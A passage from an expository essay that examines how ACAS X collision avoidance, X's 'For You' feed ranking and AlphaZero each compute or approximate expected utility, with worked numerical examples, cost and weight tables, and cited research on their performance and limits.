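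The engineers at Lincoln Laboratory proposed to describe the problem and let a computer work out the rules. They described it as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the probability of each next state is known and depends only on the present state and action. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) sets out a version in which a state consists of five variables.

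| Variable | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −4,000 to 4,000 ft | 31 |
| Own vertical rate | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Time to a potential near mid-air collision | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Advisory in force and the pilot's response to it | – | 19 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 15,093,125 grid points. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

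The system chooses from eleven actions, including issuing no advisory, advising "do not climb", and advising a climb or descent at 1,500 or 2,500 feet a minute. Some actions are available only after certain others, as in TCAS. The model also includes probabilities for how each aircraft's vertical speed will change and how quickly the pilot will respond.

The remaining ingredient is the cost of each event. These are the main ones.

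| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.0025 |
| Reversal (from climb to descend, or the other way round) | 0.008 |
| Strengthening (a faster climb or descent in the same direction) | 0.009 |
| Weakening | 0.001 |
| Advisory to manoeuvre when the aircraft are over 500 ft apart vertically | 0.01 |
| The same when they are over 1,000 ft apart | 0.03 |
| Prohibited change of advisory | 1 |

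There are also tiny rewards for issuing no advisory and for choosing the gentler ones.

On this scale, 400 alerts are as bad as one near mid-air collision. Suppose the chance of a near mid-air collision is q₀ without an alert and q₁ with one. Leaving the other terms aside, the alert is worth issuing when

q₁ + 0.0025 < q₀

or in other words when it cuts the chance by more than 0.25 percentage points. A cut from 1% to 0.6% justifies an alert, and a cut from 1% to 0.8% does not. What counts is the reduction, so a pilot facing a 30% risk should hear nothing if no manoeuvre would lower it. The other terms can raise the bar. If the aircraft are 600 feet apart vertically, an order to climb costs at least a further 0.01, so it has to cut the chance by at least 1.25 points.

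### Working backwards

That calculation assumes the system must alert now or not at all, but it can usually wait and see what the intruder does. The cost of waiting therefore depends on what the system will do later, which in turn depends on what it could do after that. Dynamic programming handles this by computing the costs at the final step first and working backward.

Let J(s, k) be the lowest expected cost the system can achieve from state s with k steps left. With no steps left it is zero. For each action a, the computer calculates

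Q(s, a, k) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′, k − 1)

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. J(s, k) is then the lowest of these values over all the actions. Having done this for every state with one step left, the computer uses the results for two steps, and so on.

In this example, the probabilities are invented, but the cost of an alert, 0.0025, is real. An intruder is descending towards the aircraft, and the system can alert now or in ten seconds. Alerting now leaves a 0.001 chance of a near mid-air collision, for an expected cost of 0.0025 + 0.001 = 0.0035. If the system waits, there is a 10% chance that the intruder will still be descending after ten seconds and a 90% chance that it will have levelled off, ending the danger.

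The calculation starts with the later decision. If the intruder is still descending, alerting leaves a 0.01 chance of a near mid-air collision and has a total expected cost of 0.0125, while staying silent leaves a 0.2 chance and has an expected cost of 0.2. The system would alert, so the expected cost of reaching that state is 0.0125. At the earlier decision, waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.00125. This is less than the 0.0035 expected cost of alerting immediately, so the system should wait. Someone who ignored the later chance to alert would calculate the expected cost of waiting as 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and would alert immediately.

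If p is the probability that the intruder keeps descending, waiting has an expected cost of 0.0125p and alerting now has an expected cost of 0.0035. The two are equal at p = 0.28, above which the system alerts. Doubling the cost of an alert raises this threshold to 0.4, because the expected costs become 0.015p for waiting and 0.006 for alerting now.

The full calculation does the same for 15 million states. It also tends to favour waiting. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated two level aircraft, only one with a collision-avoidance system, flying straight at each other, and ACAS X alerted about five seconds later than TCAS.

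### What happens each second in flight

All of this takes place on the ground, before the software is installed. The aircraft carries the results as a table. According to Stroeve, the table for the airliner version takes up 80 megabytes.

Asmar and Kochenderfer stored the expected cost of every available action at each grid point. (Holland and colleagues describe the table more loosely, as holding the best action.) Storing only the best advisory would have taken less space, but aircraft are nearly always between grid points, and software can average the costs at neighbouring points whereas it cannot average "climb" and "descend". Because the table holds costs, the aircraft itself has to compare them before it can issue an advisory, a step that the lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe does not involve.

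The software also has to work out where the aircraft are, since its sensors are imperfect. It keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, in the form of sample situations with weights. As Kochenderfer and colleagues explain, Bayes' rule updates the distribution after each observation:

new probability of s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old probability of s

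In the example, suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.2 to the intruder continuing to descend. That is below the switch point, so the system waits. It then receives an altitude reading that is three times as likely if the intruder is going to keep descending. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which makes the probability 3/7, or about 0.43. If nothing else has changed, the system now alerts.

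For each advisory, the software looks up the cost in each sample situation, takes the weighted average, and adds any costs that depend on things the table leaves out, such as how recently the last advisory began. It then issues the advisory with the lowest total. In an example from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, silence has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the pilot hears an instruction to level off (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014). The software repeats this procedure every second.

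The design therefore supports the claim that ACAS X computes expected utilities. An engineer can identify the menu, the probabilities and the costs, and trace how the comparison leads to the advisory. New evidence about the intruder changes the choice within a second, but a new cost for alerts would have no effect until engineers reran the optimisation and loaded another table. In this respect, ACAS X is less flexible than the umbrella light that multiplies.

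### Tuning the costs

Designers can choose a figure like 0.0025 by finding the value that produces the level of safety they want. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested this in 2010 for a simpler formula, in which an encounter costs 1 if it ends in conflict, plus λ if it involves an alert. They observed that designers may find it hard to think in relative costs. Nobody surveyed pilots or passengers about how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one near mid-air collision.

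Holland and colleagues describe how this worked on the full system. The team tuned it in nine rounds over fifteen months to prepare for a flight test in August 2013. In each round they set the costs, computed a table, simulated its behaviour, listed its faults and changed the costs again. They measured safety on millions of encounters generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They measured nuisance alerts by replaying more than 100,000 encounters that TCAS had recorded around 21 busy terminal areas. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator to check the timing of alerts.

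The first version was safer than TCAS, but pilots would have found it intolerable. It reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS and told pilots to cross the intruder's altitude 54% more often. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and put an infinite cost on any further reversal in the same encounter. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more of the disruptive orders to climb or descend. To correct this, the team raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

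The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. By the ninth round it was 1.48% for ACAS X, against 3.60% for TCAS. ACAS X ordered aircraft to cross altitudes 53% less often than TCAS and issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with a mild advisory and increases it if necessary. The paper gives inconsistent figures for two other reductions. The total number of alerts fell by 59% according to the abstract and summary table, but by 50% according to the discussion of the ninth round. Reversals fell by 68% according to the text and 65% according to the table.

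These large improvements come from simulation, and the team tested the ninth version on the same US model and recorded encounters that had guided the tuning. Stroeve, a safety researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, warns that this kind of process can bias a design towards the assumptions in its simulations. His own simulations, which let sensor errors and pilot behaviour vary more widely, often gave higher probabilities of a near mid-air collision than the conventional method. He also found that how pilots respond matters much more than whether they have TCAS or ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that when both aircraft carried ACAS X and one pilot took two seconds longer to respond than the standard assumption, the risk ratio rose by around 130%. The same delay raised it by around 35% with TCAS, although ACAS X remained safer.

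In 2012 XiXiDu had asked what was to stop somebody from assigning whatever utility gives the desired result. The ACAS X team openly chose its costs this way, so they are weak evidence of how bad anybody thinks the events are. In the 2013 table a strengthening has a higher cost than a reversal, although it is reversals that pilots find confusing. Among the costs added in flight, the reversal has the higher cost, as one would expect, at 0.05 if it comes within ten seconds of the last advisory, compared with 0.025 for a strengthening.

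Yet the team had less freedom than an observer who can explain any behaviour by choosing the utilities afterwards, because one set of costs has to serve for all 15 million states. Raising the cost of a reversal to fix one encounter changes the advice in thousands of others, and some of those may get worse. The table the team settles on also determines what the software will do in encounters nobody has simulated. The engineers do gain some freedom when they add a new cost term to produce behaviour that the existing terms cannot, and by 2013 there were quite a few terms.

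### Prohibitions and shortcuts

Some of the costs added in flight are infinite. In the 2013 version, one of these rules out all advisories below about 1,000 feet, and another rules them out for the first three seconds after the system starts tracking an intruder.

Taken literally, an infinite cost violates continuity, the axiom that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a gain if its probability is low enough. If a second reversal were infinitely bad, any plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to one would also have an infinite expected cost. Two such plans would tie even if one was far more likely to end in a collision. This never happens in ACAS X, because the software can always choose a permitted action, so its plans never include a prohibited one. In practice, the infinite cost rules out an action, and the software minimises expected cost over the rest.

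A finite cost would have worked as well as an infinite one. The table gives a prohibited change of advisory a cost of 1, the same as a near mid-air collision. The most an advisory can do is prevent one certain near mid-air collision, so, ignoring small terms, the system would never make a prohibited change if its cost were slightly above 1. An observer who saw only the advisories could not distinguish that cost from an infinite one, so the violation is only in the notation and does not affect the system's behaviour.

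The main table is computed without the prohibitions added in flight, so its costs may assume an action that will not be available. In the earlier example, waiting cost only 0.00125 because the system could still alert ten seconds later. If the aircraft descends below 1,000 feet in the meantime, the alert is forbidden, waiting actually costs 0.02, and the system should have alerted at once.

Prohibitions also stop two aircraft from choosing incompatible directions. The table assumes that the intruder has no collision-avoidance system. If both aircraft carry ACAS X, this assumption is false, and both systems may tell their pilots to climb even if they calculate correctly. ACAS X therefore borrows a rule from TCAS, under which an aircraft that chooses to climb sends the other a message not to climb. If they choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower radio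 address prevails, and the other complies because its system assigns an infinite cost to the prohibited direction.

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 encounters between two equipped aircraft to see how much these additions matter.

| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 4.92% |
| ACAS X with the basic coordination rule | 1.07% |
| ACAS X, also making the first advisory cooperative | 0.59% |
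| ACAS X with all the costs added in flight | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without coordination, minimising expected cost did more than five times worse than TCAS, the older rule-based system. With coordination and the other additions, it did better than TCAS and alerted in 28% of encounters, compared with 53% for TCAS. The poor result was due to the model rather than the principle of minimising expected cost, since a correct model would include the other aircraft's response. But the Lincoln Laboratory engineers had tried optimising the actions of both aircraft together, and simpler schemes performed better. ACAS X's safety is therefore partly due to hand-written rules.

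The time to a potential collision also requires a shortcut. It cannot be known exactly because either aircraft may turn, and modelling horizontal movement would add several variables and make the table too large. The optimisation therefore treats the time as known and counts it down second by second. In flight, the software keeps a probability distribution over the time and averages the table's costs over that distribution.

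The system does compute an expectation, but the costs it averages are slightly too low. They are calculated as if the system will have exact information about the time remaining from the next second onwards and will time every advisory perfectly, when in fact the time remaining will still be uncertain. This must make actions that leave a lot to be decided later, especially waiting, look somewhat better than they are.

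With several intruders, ACAS X departs further from the theory. Each extra aircraft adds at least three variables. On the same grid, three more variables for a second intruder would multiply the number of points by 31 × 25 × 41, to about 480 billion. The software therefore looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them. Adding them counts the cost of an alert once for every intruder, although the pilot hears only one alert. Asmar and Kochenderfer show how taking the larger cost instead of the sum can lead to a different choice.

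| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

The sum favours climbing and the maximum favours descending. Most of the simulations used the maximum, which guards against the worst intruder. The maximum is not an expected cost, since a pilot can collide with either aircraft. In simulations with two unequipped intruders, the choice made little difference. The risk ratio was 10.4% with the maximum and 10.3% with the sum, compared with 13.0% for TCAS.

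With a single unequipped intruder, ACAS X closely follows the rule of minimising expected cost, apart from the approximations in its table. In more crowded or coordinated encounters, expected costs are still the main input, but other rules also affect the advisory.

### Where it is approved, and whether it is machine learning

ACAS X is a family of systems, and regulators have not approved all of them for the same uses. ACAS Xa is the member meant to replace TCAS on airliners. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has accepted ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. European law was slower to change. In *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pointed out that the rules then in force would keep aircraft with ACAS X out of the airspace those rules covered.

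The European Union (2025) removed this obstacle with a regulation that took effect on 10 March 2025. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off, or may carry more than 19 passengers, must now have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The requirement does not cover unmanned aircraft, which have their own version, ACAS Xu. A guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, groups ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo, an extension for special procedures such as approaches to parallel runways. It describes the family's other variants as not yet approved for European airspace. According to Bianco's article *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, in the aviation publication Leeham News, the FAA has approved ACAS Xa in the United States under a technical standard order.

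Airlines are allowed to fly with ACAS Xa on both sides of the Atlantic, but it is unclear how widely they do. Bianco says that the system has been in use on commercial aircraft "for years", but names no airline and gives no number. European rules permit ACAS Xa but do not require it, and until March 2025 an aircraft fitted with it could not have flown to Europe. Stroeve describes TCAS version 7.1 as the system in current commercial use, and in March 2026 the standards body EUROCAE (2026) still wrote that ACAS Xa "will be the successor of TCAS II".

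The public standard specifies 362 algorithms, including those that use the table in flight, and the American standards body RTCA distributes the table itself. But Stroeve notes that the standard leaves out the decision model and the costs from which the engineers computed the table. An outsider can therefore confirm that the approved system compares expected costs, but cannot tell from the standard whether the cost assigned to an alert is still 0.0025.

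Bianco calls the mathematics behind ACAS X machine learning and says that versions on aircraft compress the table with deep neural networks. The claim about neural networks does not fit Stroeve's description of the ACAS Xa standard, which uses ordinary lookup tables. Bianco cites verification research on ACAS Xu in support, but the standard for that system also uses tables, which total 5 gigabytes.

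Whether ACAS X uses machine learning depends on how broadly one uses the term. Stroeve counts dynamic programming as a form of reinforcement learning, and engineers did fit the encounter models to radar data. But most readers would take "machine learning" to mean that the system learned its behaviour from examples or trial and error. The ACAS X table was calculated from probabilities and costs that engineers supplied, and the same inputs would always produce the same table. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, is more accurate when it contrasts the fixed rules of TCAS with a probabilistic model and a numeric lookup table. It also says that ACAS Xa "continually assesses millions of possible future states", but a computer on the ground assessed those states in advance.

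The label matters because the two methods offer different assurances. Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected cost under a given model, to within the accuracy the grid allows. A learning algorithm adjusts a policy to meet a training objective, and engineers must then check how closely the policy meets it.

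## The X feed: ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions

The engineers behind ACAS X set numerical penalties, and a computer worked out a policy from them before any aircraft took off. At X, formerly Twitter, a neural network instead learns from users' past behaviour to predict how a particular person will react to a post. A short piece of ordinary code then multiplies each prediction by a weight that X has chosen and adds up the results. The total largely decides where the post appears in "For You", X's default feed.

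Outsiders can check much of this because X publishes code. Twitter released a first version in 2023, but it lacked key parameters, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. X published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called that release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The weights became visible on 13 August, according to Antipov's article on a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026). X still withholds the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company says spammers could use them to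 get round the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

### From predictions to a score

When somebody opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand recent posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, takes in each post together with the person's history of likes, replies and other reactions. For each post it gives the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The notes that X (2026) published with the code list fifteen such reactions and give the formula:

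Final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The main weights in the August release were these.

| Reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in another way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second spent looking at it | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
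| Click "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Antipov gives most of these figures. The rest come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the code. Its figures match his wherever the two overlap.

Suppose the feed has to order two posts for one viewer, a recipe and a provocative remark about politics. The probabilities below are invented, and the other reactions are left out.

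| | Weight | Chance for recipe | Chance for remark | Recipe's points | Remark's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | −0.0432 | −0.1728 |
| Score | | | | 0.0968 | 0.1172 |

The remark goes first, because this viewer is five times as likely to reply to it. With a penalty of n for "not interested", the recipe scores 0.14 − 0.001n and the remark scores 0.29 − 0.004n, so the recipe goes first when n is above 50.

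X has since crossed that switch point, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which follows each release of the code with the help of an AI model. His figures lack independent confirmation. He reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and later −55.72. With that last figure and the other weights unchanged, the recipe scores 0.0843 and the remark 0.0671. Changing the order does not require retraining the network, because the weights are constants in a configuration file. In ACAS X, by contrast, a new cost takes effect only after engineers have computed another table.

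### Why the sum is an expected utility

The formula in the first section multiplies the probability of each complete outcome by its utility. The terms in X's formula are not separate outcomes, because a viewer can both like a post and reply to it. The two formulas still give the same answer if the utility of a combination of reactions equals the sum of their weights.

Take likes and replies to the recipe. Suppose there is a 9.5% chance that the viewer only likes it, a 0.5% chance that the viewer only replies, and a 0.5% chance of both. A like is worth 0.5, a reply 5, and both together 5.5, so the expected utility is

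0.095 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 + 0.005 × 5.5 = 0.10

The total chance of a like is 10% and that of a reply is 1%, so X's formula gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5, which is also 0.10. In general, let Rᵢ be 1 if the viewer has reaction i and 0 if not. The average of Rᵢ is the probability of the reaction, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

E[Σ wᵢRᵢ] = Σ wᵢE[Rᵢ] = Σ wᵢP(Rᵢ = 1)

Mathematicians call this linearity of expectation. It holds even if the reactions are related, for instance if people who reply to a post usually like it too. X therefore does not need to estimate the probability of every combination of reactions. Fifteen reactions have more than 32,000 possible combinations.

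In a weighted sum, the value of one reaction cannot depend on the others. An insulting reply adds the same 5 points as a grateful one. If the viewer then mutes the author, the total is 5 − 58.8, although a reply followed by a mute should arguably add nothing.

The network only has to forecast reactions. A few lines of code then do the maximising by applying the weights and sorting the results. As in ACAS X, an engineer can identify the options, the probabilities and the weights. X also writes the weights down before it ranks any posts, so nobody can choose them afterwards to fit a particular feed.

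### Weights that also correct for rarity

The formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and it doesn't count the reports the post has already received. After the August release, many users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The ratio does apply to probabilities, so an extra 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a report outweighs an extra 46 points in the chance of a like. But Antipov relays X's statement that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, which makes the report term less than half as large as the like term on average.

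According to the same comment, as described in *X published the real rules of reach*, these large weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. X gives rare reactions bigger weights so that they have some influence on the score.

This makes it hard to read the weights as utilities. In an expected utility calculation, only the probabilities should reflect how rare an outcome is. Someone who doubled the badness of getting wet because it seldom rains would carry an umbrella too often. If X considers a report 50 times as bad as a like is good, but weights it 468 times as heavily because reports are rare, it will hide some posts that are worth showing by its own values. X has not published its values and its rarity adjustments separately, so outsiders can't recover the values from the weights.

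A large weight on reports may be better justified as a stand-in for annoyance that never shows up as a reaction. Most people who dislike a post scroll past it, and a higher predicted chance of a report may mean that more of them are annoyed. Even so, the weights in the table are a strange measure of displeasure, since blocking an author carries a smaller penalty than clicking "not interested" on a post.

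The program computes the expected value of a quantity and ranks posts by it. That quantity is a utility function in the formal sense, so the procedure is still expected utility maximisation. But the weights are poor evidence of how much anybody at X cares about a user reporting a post, just as the costs that the ACAS X team tuned to get good behaviour were poor evidence of how bad anybody thought an alert was.

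### What happens after the sum

X says in its notes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. The remaining heuristics still change the ranking considerably. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August code with the help of AI, describes several adjustments to the score.

Posts from strangers keep only 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. If the political remark comes from a stranger and the recipe is an original post by somebody the viewer follows, the remark's score drops from 0.1172 to 0.0879 and the recipe goes first, even with August's weights. This is still expected utility maximisation of a sort, because multiplying a post's whole score by 0.75 has the same effect as multiplying each of its weights by 0.75. A like on a stranger's post is then worth 0.375 instead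 of 0.5. Redescribing outcomes in this way can make any behaviour look rational after the fact, as the earlier example of regret showed, but X fixed the discount in advance and applies it to every post of that kind.

The discount makes the zero point of the scale matter, which it doesn't in the basic theory. A stranger's post with a score of 0.14 is discounted to 0.105, which still ranks above the recipe's 0.0968. If 0.1 is added to both scores before the discount, the stranger's post ends up with 0.18 and ranks below the recipe's 0.1968. An earlier version of the code, which Mintlify's *Scoring and Ranking* reproduces, did add a constant before applying the discounts. The program also compresses negative scores into a narrow band above zero. Without such a step, a discount would raise the scores of bad posts, because three quarters of −4 is −3.

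Another adjustment discounts an author's later posts in a batch. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and none falls below 25%. The value of a post therefore depends on what else is in the feed. Expected utility theory can handle this if the options are entire feeds instead of single posts, but a thousand candidates allow more than 10⁶⁴ sets of 35. X instead uses these discounts as a shortcut, along with a later step that trades a post's score against its similarity to other posts. That step is set to 0.65 on a scale where 1 would mean that only the score counts.

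The program may move one post up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position in the feed, even though its score is too low for that position. The post must have fewer than 1,000 views and an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. X gives up some expected reactions now but learns how people respond to something new. A theorist could count that information as part of the post's utility, but the weighted sum has no term for it.

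Filters remove other posts regardless of their score. Before scoring, the software drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. After scoring, it selects 50 posts but shows only about 35, using the spares to replace any that fail the final checks for spam, violence and similar content. These checks are stricter for viewers who don't follow the author. Finally, the software may reorder the remaining posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

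### No plan for the session

The transformer scores each post without using the other candidates as input. According to X's notes, this keeps a post's score from depending on the rest of the batch and lets the system reuse scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a viewer who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool.

The score also leaves out a post's effect on the rest of the session. Suppose the political remark is worth 0.1172 on its own but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the viewer closes the app in disgust. If 34 more posts would have followed, worth 0.1 each, putting the remark first loses 0.05 × 3.4 = 0.17 in expected value, which is more than the remark is worth. A system that planned the whole session would put it last or leave it out. X's formula counts the annoyance only if it shows up in a reaction to that post, such as a mute. ACAS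 X does compare plans, because its cost of waiting includes the alerts it may issue later.

The weight on following an author is a partial exception, since a new follow can bring more of that author's posts into later feeds. The ranking is close to expected utility maximisation if each post is treated as a separate choice, but it is a much cruder way to choose an evening's reading because it leaves out how one post affects the viewer's response to the next.

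### Whose utility?

In the umbrella example, the person who risked getting wet also supplied the utilities. In the feed, X sets the weights, while the viewer's habits determine the probabilities. Someone who hates political arguments but can't resist joining them will have a high probability of replying to political posts. The formula adds 5 points to a post's score for each expected reply and has no term for the viewer's regret.

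X presents the negative weights as a service to viewers because they push down "content the user would likely dislike". But X also has a financial interest in reactions. Social media platforms get most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they need people to stay and look at advertisements. Engagement (clicks, likes, replies and time spent) helps bring in that revenue whether or not viewers are glad they stayed.

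Ranking by predicted reactions also has practical advantages. "Engagement is easy to measure", says Ziv Epstein, a researcher now at MIT, in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Every visit produces new data without anyone filling in a form. X says that learning relevance from reactions, instead of having engineers define it, makes its data pipelines much simpler.

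Economists would call this an appeal to revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. The tests in the second section check whether a record of choices is consistent with some set of preferences. X assumes which preferences the record reveals without checking for consistency. It counts a reply in a post's favour and, according to Mick, gives bookmarks no weight.

People who write posts can also learn to produce the reaction without the quality it should indicate. After X published its weights, *X published the real rules of reach* advised readers to write posts that people forward. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to posts with that label will not count, but Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this is on in the ranking. The same problem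 arises with Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot, which could earn its reward by having dirt brought in. Predicting replies more accurately would not solve it, because the posts do get replies.

### Engagement against what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement was a good proxy for users' preferences on Twitter. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and asked users about the posts. In an article of the same title, Pandey and Milli, two of the researchers, describe the study as a randomised controlled experiment. The team registered its plan in advance and did not need Twitter's cooperation, so the company had no control over the design.

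The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm picked to those they would have seen with the newest posts first, a simpler rule that requires no predictions or weights. Milli and colleagues therefore suggested that the algorithm does a poor job of satisfying users' stated preferences. It may still have produced much more engagement, which is what it was calculating.

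The researchers then considered a ranking based on stated preferences. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but it might have reinforced echo chambers, where people hear mainly from their own side. Stated preferences are therefore not necessarily a good utility function for a public forum, even if they are a better guide to what each person wants.

The experiment is weak evidence about the weights X published in 2026. Milli and colleagues circulated a version of the paper in 2023, when Twitter used a different model and formula. In the 2023 formula, as CSMaP describes it, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. In August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth five. The penalties, the filters and the share of posts from strangers may also have changed. Even for the old system, the experiment compared complete rankings, so it cannot show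 how much of the hostility came from the weight on replies. It also re-ranked existing posts, so it cannot show what people would write if they knew that stated preferences decided their reach.

A newer study suggests that the mismatch persists. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's feeds against their answers. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that agreed with them. The researchers compared "For You" with the feed that shows only followed accounts, so part of the difference could come from the step that finds strangers' posts, before any weight applies. They also built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that the extension could echo a person's tastes.

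The weighted sum can also include predictions about things other than engagement. X could ask some viewers whether they were glad to have seen a post, train the network to predict the answer, and add that prediction to the sum with its own weight. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the feed already has a place for an occasional survey in the twelfth position. But far fewer people will answer a survey than like a post, so the predictions would probably be less accurate, and X would still have to decide how much weight to give a good answer relative to a like.

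## Game-playing programs, with and without built-in search

X's feed scores each post without planning the rest of the session, but a chess program that ignored its opponent's replies would soon lose its queen. ACAS X's engineers did its planning in advance by dynamic programming, which was feasible because they had to evaluate only 15 million states. Chess has far too many positions for that, so AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), plans during the game and examines only a small sample of the possible continuations.

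### How AlphaZero evaluates a position

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, as a first guess at what to play, and an estimate v of the game's expected result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

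Training starts from a network with random settings. The program plays against itself (44 million games, in the case of chess), and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², where z is the actual result. The v that makes this error smallest on average is the mean result. Suppose the network cannot tell ten training positions apart, and the player to move won six of the games, drew three and lost one. The best v for all ten is

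0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5

This is an expected utility, which the network outputs directly. It didn't have to estimate three probabilities and multiply them by three utilities, because averaging over games already weighted the utilities.

The program's value estimate, v, is a single number, so a value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. An engineer therefore can't change what a draw is worth by editing a constant, as X can with the weight of a reply in its recommendation algorithm. Because v predicts the results of games between copies of the program, a risky trap may work better against a weaker opponent than v suggests.

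During a game, AlphaZero improves on its first guess with Monte Carlo tree search. It runs a series of simulations, 800 per move in training. Each follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score. For MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give the formula in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

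score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network initially gave the move, n is the number of simulations that have followed the move, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The factor c grows slowly and is about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability or which the search has rarely followed.

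The running average is an odd kind of expectation, because chess involves no chance. Suppose a move allows two replies, which leave the program with values of 0.8 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. A competent opponent will choose the second. But if 30 of 100 simulations followed the first reply and 70 followed the second, the average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The 30% is the share of the search spent on the first reply, not a forecast of what the opponent will do. As the search continues, a larger share of the simulations follows the opponent's better reply, and the average moves towards 0.2.

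Traditional chess programs such as Stockfish assume the best reply at every step, a method called minimax. AlphaZero instead averages its neural network's evaluations of the positions it searches. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the final decision. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The programs also had different evaluation methods and hardware, so the match doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

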